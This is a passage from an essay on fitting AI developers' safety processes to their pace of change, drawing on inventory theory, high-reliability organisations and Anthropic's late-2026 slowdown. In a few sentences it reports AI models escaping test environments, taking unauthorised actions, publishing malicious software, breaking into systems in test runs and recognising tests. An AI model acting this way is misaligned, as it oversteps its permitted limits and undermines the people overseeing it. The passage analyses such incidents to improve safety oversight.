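It may do so because other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a missing unit costs 9 in total, of which the developer bears 1 and outsiders bear 8. A missing unit then costs the developer the same as an unneeded one, so it would choose 10 units however unpredictable its models became. The best amount for everyone together would be 12.6 units, or 15.1 if the standard deviation doubled, so unpredictability widens the gap between the developer's choice and the best amount for everyone.

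Unlike an ornament in the stockroom, a safeguard may not work. If only half of each unit of preparation worked, each effective unit would cost the developer 2. The developer would then do best to buy 23.4 units, almost twice as many as before, and accept slightly less protection. If only a tenth worked, each effective unit would cost as much as its benefit, and the developer would have no reason to buy any. Doubts about whether preparation works can therefore justify either more of it or less, and nobody knows how productive most AI safety research is.

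Competition makes a surplus more harmful, because a developer that spends longer than necessary on safety may lose its lead to a less careful one. If this tripled the harm from each surplus unit, the best amount of preparation would fall from 12.6 to 11.3. The extra harm would largely disappear if competitors prepared just as thoroughly, so the right amount for one developer depends partly on what the others do. Several developers already measure their risks relative to their competitors', and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

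### Preparing for dangers nobody foresees

Unlike the shop, which knows that its customers will want ornaments, a developer may not know which danger to prepare for. Extra tests for biological weapons are little use if the next model is dangerous in some other way. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky centred *Searching for Safety* (1988) on this problem. He argued that resilience, which means learning from errors and recovering from them, is usually a better strategy than trying to prevent harm in advance.

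Wildavsky contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything until they can show it is safe. He called anticipation "a mode of control by a central mind", according to the essay *Carrying the Fire*. That mind has to predict a danger correctly to prevent it. But many of the most serious risks are surprises, so Wildavsky thought it more rational to improve the general ability to withstand them, partly by becoming wealthier. *Risks in the Modern World*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, uses this argument to criticise regulators for examining the risks of going too fast while largely ignoring those of going too slowly.

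The argument for general preparation is strong when forecasts are poor. Suppose a developer faces twenty possible dangers, knows that one will occur, and can't tell which. It can afford complete defences against five, which gives it a 25% chance of preventing the damage. Or it can spend the same money on people and systems that would reduce the damage from any of the twenty by 60%. On average, the second plan prevents more than twice as much damage. If forecasters could narrow the list to six, the five defences would have an 83% chance of covering the right danger, and the first plan would be better.

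Comparing average losses leaves out the main objection to resilience, which is that society must survive the first failure. Suppose the full damage would be 100 and a good response would reduce it to 40. A society that can recover from a loss of 50 will survive whichever danger occurs, and can learn from it. If it can recover only from a loss of 30, the response will never be enough, while the five specific defences would still have given it a one-in-four chance of survival. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His disagreement with people who fear an AI catastrophe is therefore partly about how many AI dangers belong in that category.

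Some failures clearly don't require preparation in advance. For example, OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and learn from it. But nobody can recall stolen model weights, so a developer has to protect them beforehand. It can do this without predicting what a thief would use them for, because good security helps against many different dangers.

Resilience also has to be built before an accident, because a response team needs training and systems for shutting down a model need to work the first time. The stock-planning rule can help a developer decide how much of this capacity to hold in reserve, since the developer may be able to estimate the amount of unexpected work without knowing what it will be. Developers who are unsure what kind of danger to expect have a reason to move effort from specific defences to general ones. If they are unsure how much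 work to expect, that is a reason to increase the total effort, as long as preparing too little is the worse error.

### More preparation with fewer rules

When progress is unpredictable and preparing too little is worse than preparing too much, the stock-planning rule implies more preparation and contingency theory implies less formality. These are compatible because contingency theory is mainly about how formal the preparation is, not how much of it there is. As with Galbraith's remedies, a developer can do both, for instance by doubling its number of testers and shortening their manual.

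A two-person safety team might spend all its time following a 200-page procedure written for the last model. When an unfamiliar model arrives, the team has both too little capacity and too many rules. Adding a chapter to the procedure would leave even less time for the new model, and cutting the team's budget would leave fewer people to examine it.

For the same reason, evidence about one kind of misfit can't settle questions about the other. The supply-chain studies measured stock, capacity and speed of response, so they have little bearing on how many written rules a safety team should have. In the simulation by Davis and colleagues, too little structure was the worse error, but structure meant only rules, so the result has little bearing on how much stock or capacity to hold or how fast to respond.

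The amount of preparation and how formal it is are partly linked. Twenty testers need more coordination than two, and some of that coordination will probably take the form of written rules. Some rules are also a form of preparation. For example, an agreement about who may shut down a model outside working hours is useful even when the danger is unfamiliar.

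## Can a safety process be both strict and quick?

An aircraft carrier has a steep hierarchy and detailed rules, but its crew has to react within seconds when something goes wrong on the flight deck. Burns and Stalker's theory gives little reason to expect that combination to work well. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations in 1984 that did dangerous work every day and had few accidents. They looked at carriers, air traffic control, nuclear power stations and electricity networks, and such organisations became known as high-reliability organisations.

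### Authority that moves with the workload

One of the three, Todd La Porte, described with Paula Consolini how carriers and air traffic control centres change how they make decisions as the work speeds up. Their article, *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), distinguishes three modes. In the routine mode, people follow standard procedures and the higher-ranking person settles disagreements. When many planes have to land in a short time, the organisation moves to a high-tempo mode, in which the people with the most relevant skill decide, whatever their rank, and coordinate directly with each other. Colleagues gather around a busy air traffic controller to watch for conflicts the controller may have missed, and supervisors help more than they command. In the emergency mode, used for specific dangers such as a fire on deck, everyone carries out a task they have practised many times.

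The hierarchy remains in place throughout, and the organisation returns to it when the pressure drops. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, a study of two nuclear-powered carriers, also found that decision processes often changed and that men at the lowest levels could make important decisions. For example, a junior sailor who sees a danger on the deck can halt flight operations without asking an officer first. The rule is strict about what has to happen, and it is quick because whoever is nearest makes the decision.

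Long experience is only part of the explanation. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1998; first published in 1987) challenged the view that organisations doing such work will sooner or later fail spectacularly. Air traffic control and electricity companies emphasise long training and stable teams, but the navy performs well with a young and largely inexperienced crew. Rochlin and colleagues point out that half of a carrier's officers leave each year, and that the working environment has to "rebuild itself from scratch" about every eighteen months. This is encouraging for AI developers, whose safety teams are also young.

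Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts found similar flexibility in a 2001 study of a fire department that used the incident command system, a standard set of roles for managing emergencies. The first officer to arrive takes command, fills only the roles the fire requires, and adds others if the fire grows. People switch roles as conditions change, and someone with special expertise can take over decisions while the formal commander keeps the position. If the plan fails, the commander can pull everyone back and start again with a different structure. Firefighters may improvise with their tools and routines, but only within limits, because a crew that follows its own plan can endanger another.

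In both settings, defined roles make it easier to change quickly. A firefighter can take over a role in minutes because everyone already knows what it involves. Consistent with this, Sine and colleagues found that internet start-ups did better when founders' roles were clear.

### Perrow's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubts that any organisation can manage the most dangerous technologies this way. In *Accidents, Normal*, he classifies systems by two properties. A system is complex if small failures can combine in ways that nobody anticipated, and tightly coupled if a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for a missing teacher or delay a mistaken decision. A dam is tightly coupled but easy to understand. Nuclear power plants are both complex and tightly coupled.

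At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, three of which had happened before. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Barkett and colleagues place more of the blame on the operators.

Perrow argues that when a system is tightly coupled, so that failures spread fast, people at the top have to make the decisions because only they can see the whole system. But when a system is complex, so that failures combine unexpectedly, operators near the equipment have to decide because only they can make sense of what is happening. A system with both properties needs both kinds of control at once, which may be impossible. Perrow therefore thinks society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could cause the worst disasters.

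La Porte and Consolini's modes are a partial answer, because an organisation can centralise at some times and decentralise at others. But switching between the two doesn't help when a failure is spreading fast and nobody understands it, which is the case Perrow worries about.

The psychologist Karl Weick proposed in 1987 that a shared culture could provide both kinds of control at once. If people have learned the same assumptions and priorities, their separate decisions will fit together without orders from the centre. An aircraft carrier's crew builds such habits through constant drill, but a new safety team probably doesn't have them yet.

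The most practical answer is to loosen the coupling. Air traffic control did this with rules that keep planes further apart and in narrow lanes, so one error is less likely to cause a collision. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* adds that tight coupling leads to complexity, so a looser design should also be easier to understand.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both sides of the debate and object, among other things, to treating reliability as safety. A machine can do exactly what its designers specified every time and still hurt people, and a machine that often shuts itself down may be unreliable but safe. Similarly, an AI developer whose tests always finish on time has a reliable process but may be testing for the wrong danger.

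The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate because organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and safety lost out to group interests, production pressure and "macho" values. Perrow is not a neutral source, since he founded the rival theory. A defender of high-reliability theory could also note that no American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Still, Sagan's cases are good evidence that strict discipline doesn't guarantee learning.

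An AI developer's work is loosely coupled in some places and tightly coupled in others. A release can usually wait a week while specialists argue about a strange result. An AI agent with internet access leaves much less time, as became clear when Claude published malicious software during a test. Cutting a test network off from the internet would give the people who understand the model time to work out what it is doing, much as separation rules gave air traffic controllers more time.

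### Rules that help people do the work

Adler and Borys (1996) argue in *Two Types of Bureaucracy* that the type of rules matters as well as the number, which is what people often complain about. Enabling rules help employees do their work and fix problems that come up in it. Coercive rules are meant to make employees comply and to show managers who hasn't complied.

The distinction comes from the design of machines. In the 1970s, Xerox's photocopiers became so complicated that users often walked away from a paper jam. Xerox had tried to make a copier that needed no intelligence from its user, and had advertised one with a monkey operating it. It eventually redesigned the machines to show users how they worked, so that people could clear jams themselves and jams would be less of a problem even if they were just as common.

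Adler and Borys apply the same idea to procedures. Enabling procedures let users fix problems, explain the reasons for each step, show how the task fits into the wider process, and allow for exceptions. At one company with a quality certificate, engineers wrote the procedures and workers had to sign them. Workers thought the signatures were meant to protect managers, and secretly worked around the rules. At NUMMI, a car plant in California that used Toyota's methods, workers timed their own jobs and wrote down the best method in great detail. If someone departed from the method, either that person needed training or the method needed changing.

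NUMMI's rules were at least as strict as those of an ordinary car plant. Enabling rules can also be quicker to revise. Toyota's plants in Japan changed the speed of the assembly line every month and had the whole workforce update its methods each time. The big American carmakers avoided such changes because each one required engineers to recalculate every job and foremen to renegotiate the work with every worker.

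Another company found that its engineers, when short of time, were skipping steps in the procedure for changing a product's design. Some changes did not need every step. The company replaced the procedure with four, and gave guidelines for choosing among them. Engineers could then skip steps openly, and managers knew which ones had been skipped.

The theory has weaknesses as a guide to safety. Adler and Borys built it from case studies and earlier research, and it mainly predicts how employees feel about rules, so it leaves open whether enabling rules prevent accidents. It also requires employees and the organisation to share goals to some extent. An enabling rule can become coercive. One company introduced a tracking system to help engineers see where their work stood, but some managers soon used it to pressure their staff and disparage other departments. A senior manager had to insist that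 the procedures were "tools, not weapons". In a later article, *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy*, Adler argued that employees usually experience bureaucracy as enabling and coercive at the same time.

Some safety rules have to be coercive because, like a rule that blocks a dangerous release, they exist partly to stop people who want to go ahead. The developer can still explain the reasons for such a rule and specify what evidence would lift the block, which would make staff less likely to look for a way around it.

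### Different safety models for different conditions

Safety researchers have their own version of contingency theory. In *Safety management in different high-risk domains*, Gudela Grote (2011) examined how well methods from one dangerous industry suit another. She argues more broadly that safety management should depend on how much uncertainty an organisation faces and how it can handle that uncertainty. An organisation can reduce uncertainty through standard procedures and automation, absorb it by letting local staff respond and recover, or deliberately create it by encouraging experiments that lead to new knowledge.

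In a single day, a surgical team may follow a routine for a planned operation and then have to be both disciplined and adaptable in an emergency. Afterwards, the team discusses what happened without much regard to rank. Grote thinks such a team needs to keep checking which kind of situation it is in.

Vincent and Amalberti (2016), in *Safer Healthcare*, describe three models of safety.

| Model | Examples | Who has the authority | How people stay safe |
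|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-adaptive | Deep-sea fishing, wartime flying, trauma care | Individual experts | Personal skill, recovery from trouble and a few core procedures |
| High-reliability | Firefighting, merchant shipping, planned surgery | The team | Rehearsed routines that the group can adapt |
| Ultra-safe | Airlines, nuclear power, blood transfusion | Regulators and supervisors | Standard procedures, automation and avoiding exposure to danger |

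Ultra-safe organisations depend on being able to refuse dangerous work, as European airlines did when they stopped flying after an Icelandic volcano erupted in 2010. But a fishing crew that avoided every storm would lose its best catches. Vincent and Amalberti estimate that the best operators using a given safety model are about ten times safer than the worst. Larger gains require a change of model, which is possible only if working conditions change too. Amalberti has also argued that imposing a model that doesn't suit the task is counterproductive.

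Comparing industries can't show that the safety model causes the difference in safety, because fishing in a storm would be more dangerous than flying however each was managed. An industry's class also depends on the criterion used. Nuclear power counts as ultra-safe here because its accidents are rare, but Perrow puts it among the most worrying technologies because an accident could be so large.

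Switching between approaches to safety can be dangerous. Fighter pilots follow an ultra-safe approach in peacetime and an adaptive one in war. In the first days of a campaign they miss opportunities because they are out of practice at adapting, and when they come home some continue to break rules. Hospitals can avoid some switching by having separate teams for emergency and planned surgery, so that emergencies don't disrupt routine work. Even the most adaptive teams that Vincent and Amalberti describe strictly follow a small core of procedures.

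### Design choices for an AI developer

Nobody appears to have tested these ideas at an AI developer, so the design choices below are inferences from other fields.

A developer could start with a few stopping rules that don't change when work speeds up. For example, staff would end any test in which a model reaches a system it isn't permitted to access, and nobody could release a model with a known dangerous ability until its safeguards had passed their tests. The rules should be few enough for everyone to remember. Having only a few also fits the simulation by Davis and colleagues, in which unpredictable conditions favoured simpler rules.

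The test methods should be much easier to change. The specialist in charge of tests of hacking ability could rewrite one the same afternoon and record the reason, without waiting for a committee. Adding safeguards should be easier than removing them, because a developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to drop inconvenient tests. A specialist could add a test or stop a run alone, but would need the agreement of someone outside the product team to remove a required test or restart the run.

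Developers need to name the people who hold emergency authority, appoint deputies and rehearse its use. Otherwise, on-call staff may let a test continue after an alert, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has since introduced an automatic pause that doesn't require a person to decide to stop. An automatic stop may be the only kind fast enough for agents that act in seconds.

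Spare reviewers make a strict process faster, and queueing theory shows why. Suppose models arrive at random times, one team reviews them one at a time, and the length of a review varies widely. If an average review takes S days and the team is busy for a fraction ρ of its time, the average time from a model's arrival to the end of its review is:

T = S / (1 − ρ)

With five-day reviews and a team that is busy 80% of the time, a model takes an average of 25 days to clear review, including the wait. If the team is busy 95% of the time, the average is 100 days, although the reviews are no more thorough. A manager who sees reviewers idle for a fifth of the week and gives them other work would therefore make releases much slower. The queue would be shorter if models arrived at regular intervals, but it would still grow steeply as the team's spare time ran out.

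Automated tests help for the same reason. If they cut the average review from five days to four, a team that was busy 80% of the time is now busy 64% of the time, and the average wait falls by more than half, from 25 days to about 11. The improvement lasts only if the developer doesn't respond by shrinking the team.

### One release in two modes

A hypothetical developer has six reviewers, two of whom have no planned work. A new version of its model arrives on a Monday, and automated tests run overnight.

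In the ordinary mode, every result falls within the range the team forecast. Two reviewers read the results, check a sample of transcripts and spend three days exploring the model without a script. They find nothing that would change the decision. The release officer, who runs the schedule, signs the approval on the eighth day. The officer's rank and the standard procedure are enough to approve the release because the model is much like the last one.

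Now suppose that in the overnight tests, the new version completes 24 of the 30 steps in a simulated attack. The previous version completed 9, and the team expected this one to complete about 12. The developer has agreed in advance that a result this far outside the forecast starts the high-tempo mode.

The hacking specialist now decides what to test next, and the release officer finds the people and computers to do it. Both spare reviewers join. By Tuesday evening the specialist has written a harder test, because the old one can't measure much more progress. The group meets for fifteen minutes each morning, and anyone who has seen something odd describes it.

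On Thursday the model tries to contact an address outside the test network. The most junior tester on duty stops the run at once, as the rule requires, without having to justify the decision first. Engineers find and close a connection that someone had left open. The specialist and a security manager from outside the product team then jointly approve a restart.

The following week, the team finds that the model's safeguards fail to block some of its new abilities. The fixed rule prevents a release, even though a competitor has just announced its own model. Engineers improve the safeguards, the tests pass, and the release officer signs on the nineteenth day. Over the next week, the team decides which of the improvised tests to keep, and the specialist's extra authority ends.

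The release took 11 days longer than in the ordinary mode, but the response to each problem was faster. The specialist had a new test within a day, and the tester stopped the run within moments. Only a surprising result or a safety incident should trigger this mode. If a competitor's announcement could trigger it, managers could claim an emergency to rush a release. The fighter pilots' experience suggests that the mode also needs a definite end, because people who get used to making exceptions may keep making them.

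### Where the comparison breaks down

Aircraft carriers became safer over decades, as crews learned from thousands of accidents. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia. Better organisation explains only part of the fall, because the fleet also shrank and its aircraft and ships improved.

An AI developer has far fewer releases to learn from than an aircraft carrier has landings. Suppose a problem arises once in every hundred landings or releases. A carrier with a hundred landings a day would face it daily, while a developer that releases twelve models a year would face it about once in eight years. By then, the models and most of the staff would have changed. A carrier also loses its experienced people quickly, but their replacements land mostly the same planes.

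Developers run far more tests than they release models. Break-ins occurred in about one in 23,500 of the test runs Anthropic searched in July. A developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will therefore see such failures repeatedly and can learn from them, as an aircraft carrier's crew learns from near misses. The high-reliability approach should transfer better to controlling agents during tests than to judging whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.

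The original research also started from organisations that already had good records. Other organisations may have had the same habits and failed, and a study of successes would not include them. A good record can also be partly luck. Perrow reports that after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that could have been as deadly. They caused no comparable disaster because conditions such as the wind or the number of people nearby were different. A manager at one of those plants might have taken the lack of a disaster as evidence that its safety process was working.

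People on an aircraft carrier also have a stronger personal interest in safety than AI developers do, since a mistake may kill them or their friends. Most of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on outsiders, so a developer can't rely as much on shared goals when it hands authority to whoever is nearest the problem. Fires and aircraft also don't behave differently during an exercise, whereas AI models increasingly recognise tests.

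Rehearsal is limited by what a developer can foresee. In *Reducing unknown risk*, Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues describe a significant gap between the accidents that companies' safety systems foresee and the major accidents that happen. A developer can usefully practise shutting down a model without knowing what might make a shutdown necessary. But it is much harder to practise recognising a danger that nobody has seen before, and stopping rules only help once a person or an automated test detects a reason to use them.

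## Can a developer slow its progress to fit its safety work?

The developer in the opening example, whose two-month reviews fell behind monthly changes to its model, could instead make an important change only every two months. The original team would then keep up without working any differently.

Contingency theory usually leaves this option out because it treats the environment as given and focuses on how an organisation should adapt. In 1972 John Child argued that leaders have a "strategic choice". They can decide which markets to enter or leave, and a powerful company can influence the markets it is already in. If the company is doing well enough, they can also accept somewhat lower performance in exchange for a structure they prefer. An organisation can therefore improve the fit between its structure and its circumstances by changing either one.

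AI developers have more control over their pace than most companies, because much of the change their safety staff must keep up with comes from their own research. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the release of its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. But a developer can't control its rivals' releases or the methods other researchers publish. If it slows down alone, its own models become easier to review, but the danger from other companies' models may not fall.

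### What Anthropic slowed down in November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic announced measures that affect different stages of development. The first was to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the delay, according to a passage from his essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training earlier in the year after incidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI did so when an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Anthropic did so when Claude took unauthorised actions, according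 to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026).

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. That wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

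A pause on releases protects the public from misuse of the new model, but Anthropic's researchers can still use that model to build its successor. The 14-day wait and the limits on internal use address this problem. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These transfers both add people to safety work and take them away from capability research.

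Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing down without stopping. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, so time to build it carefully is valuable. But Amodei calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

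Amodei also expects other companies to copy good practices, which the essay calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If the same happens with pacing, Anthropic's delay could slow its rivals too.

### How much time the measures buy

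The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, called the announcement a step in the right direction but not nearly enough. The group estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

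The estimate is so low because Anthropic did not stop its other research. While the training run waits, staff can keep improving their methods and use the idle computers for experiments, so the run starts later but with better methods. If all progress had stopped for six weeks, the time horizon would be about 20% shorter, assuming it doubles every 129 days. A delay of two or three days makes it only 1% to 2% shorter.

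The 14-day wait could matter more, since it recurs with every new model. If Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

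These figures measure how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, but a delay can also be useful in other ways. Anthropic has to have security in place before its next model's weights exist, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Starting the training run six weeks later gives the security team six more weeks to prepare, however much the researchers achieve in the meantime.

If the delay makes dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days later, Anthropic has probably also given up little of its research lead, even if it loses some sales. Amodei, however, calls six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected a heavy loss.

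Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a pause is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a deception. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's, so they are better able than the public to check.

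### The case against slowing alone

The main objection to slowing down is that a less careful developer may get ahead. A second commenter on the same post gave a numerical example. Suppose the transition to very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads it and a 60% chance if another company does. Anthropic would then make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

How much stopping would lower the chance of a good outcome depends on how likely Anthropic was to lead. With a one-in-three chance of leading, staying in the race gives a 67% chance of a good outcome, against 60% if it stops. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by seven percentage points whether or not Anthropic leads, the advantage disappears. Mowshowitz (2026) raises this possibility in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that by staying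 at the front, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz considers even those practices badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that leading accelerates the field and that a company can also set an example from behind, though a less powerful one.

Delay also postpones benefits. OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, write that AI is already speeding up science and helping to find treatments for diseases. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and argue that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

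OpenAI proposes that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human abilities. They would raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that careful companies need shared rules so they don't fall behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

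OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The score is hard to dispute, but overall progress is a poor guide to particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI also suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more directly related to the danger.

Under an older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses the relevant work, and the other developers do the same once notified. They resume only after they have analysed the danger and reached agreed safety thresholds. No developer would fall behind if all of them paused, but one that secretly continued would gain a great deal, and the simplest version relies on public pressure alone. Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September, but Siddiqui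 (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be difficult.

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than that lead, so it probably requires an international deal. The AI Futures Project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating with China. If China refused, the group would have American developers resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

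Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about what a law should limit. One option is to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. The other, which Amodei prefers, is to block the training or release of more capable models until their safeguards also improve. Amodei thinks this gives companies a reason to make models safer, since safer models can proceed. But somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough. A cap on computing power is easier to check, although inspectors would still have to decide which work counts as research. Under a cap, however, a company would gain nothing from better safeguards.

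### A model of risk ceilings and deadlines

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built an economic model to find out when a regulator can promise both a limit on danger and a limit on delay. It starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months. Throughout, a developer divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers (45% at full speed), capability research (50%) and safety research (5%). Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard, roughly the chance per month that it happens, is:

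λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e<sup>−S</sup>

F is the capability of the newest model. The term h(F) is the danger of keeping a model that capable in use for a month, and k(F) is the danger of each further step in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard of all later models.

Slowing down helps only if the developer uses the extra time to increase S. Otherwise, the developer takes the same steps over more months, with no step any safer, and the world is exposed to the existing models for longer, so the total danger increases.

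In the main scenario, the ceiling allows a chance of catastrophe of just under 5% a month across three companies, and the deadline allows every milestone to arrive up to 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing goes to safety. The research therefore takes at least 17.2 months, and the deadline leaves 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

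Gan proposes that the developer put all its computing into safety research for a year, then follow the full-speed development schedule a year late. By then its computing has quadrupled, so the same development takes 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the rest goes to safety research. Under this plan, the developer keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed.

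At that minimum productivity, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% assumes the higher, original productivity, so a comparison at equal productivity would favour the plan even more. Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. They would get nothing for the first 30 months, but computing and AI quality grow so quickly in the model that most of the five-year value comes near the end.

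The inputs, including the 18 months, the 75% risk and the year of delay that the lead over a rival allows, are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan says they are not estimates. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median risk estimates are only 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk doesn't change the minimum productivity, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, but it means the same cost to customers removes much less risk.

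The model also assumes that computing power keeps growing whatever the developer does, but a real company that served no customers for two and a half years would lose the income that pays for its chips. The model treats the rival only as a deadline, so the rival can't respond by slowing down or speeding up.

### Whether extra time becomes protection

The disagreement about pacing depends most on how productive safety research is, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much it reduces risk. The table applies Gan's formula for the simplest case, in which a developer stops all capability research at the start, keeps safety research at its usual 5% of computing, and then resumes capability research at full speed. The developer's computing does not grow during the pause. Each figure is the remaining risk of catastrophe, which is 75% without a pause.

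| Productivity of safety research | Six-week pause | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 71% | 40% | 18% | 3% |
| Half of that | 73% | 57% | 41% | 14% |
| A tenth of that | 75% | 72% | 69% | 61% |
| Zero | 75% | 76% | 76% | 78% |

The 40% is the AI Futures Project's figure for a regime in which outside assessors cap each company's risk. Gan treated that regime as a one-year pause and chose the productivity to match the 40%, so the top row isn't independent evidence that pauses work.

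Even in that row, making the risk very small takes years, which is close to Lifland's position. But a developer can also put more computing into safety. If all its computing went to safety research during a one-year pause, the remaining risk would be about 9% instead of 40%. How long a developer needs therefore depends on how it uses its computers and staff while it waits, and Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people may matter more than the six weeks.

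The little direct evidence available suggests that how much a slowdown helps safety work depends on the task. In April, Anthropic froze its training environments for a month. This probably did improve safety, because the company found flaws of a kind that can teach a model to break into other systems. Karnofsky thought that defences against state-backed hackers might require a pause of years. Research on how to align superintelligent AI may be even less predictable, because nobody knows which discoveries it still needs.

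Gan reports that Amodei thinks safety researchers achieve much more now than they could a few years ago, because current models help them. If stronger models will help even more, a developer might do better to pause later. In Gan's scenario, pausing later is better only under fairly demanding conditions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early safety knowledge stops applying to later models, the best time to start a one-year pause is a little after nine months. Starting then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for starting immediately. If early knowledge keeps its value, starting immediately is best even if productivity triples.

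Starting a pause too late is worse than starting it too early. Three quarters of the danger in the full-speed scenario falls in the last three months. If safety research keeps its usual share of computing, a pause that begins after about month 16 increases the total risk, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. A pause at the start reduces the total risk even if safety research is only about a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes. The calculation leaves out rivals and lost benefits, so sceptics of an early pause need to base their case on those factors, unless they think safety research is almost worthless.

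A developer that doesn't know how productive its research will be has a reason not to fix the length of a pause in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) studied a related problem, in which society is unsure how it will learn about a technology's dangers. According to Gan's summary of their result, a speed limit that adapts to what people learn gives the best worst-case guarantee. Anthropic's delay is loosely adaptive, since Amodei said the delay could continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic itself will decide whether it is satisfied, while its competitors continue to train their models.

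## How could the fit be measured?

A developer that slows down or adds testers needs a way to tell whether its safety work now suits its pace of change. Organisation researchers have measured fit in several ways, and the measure they choose can determine what they find. Venkatraman (1986), in *The Concept of Fit in Strategy Research*, distinguished six meanings of fit. Researchers had often argued for one meaning and then tested another.

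| Meaning | What fit is | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
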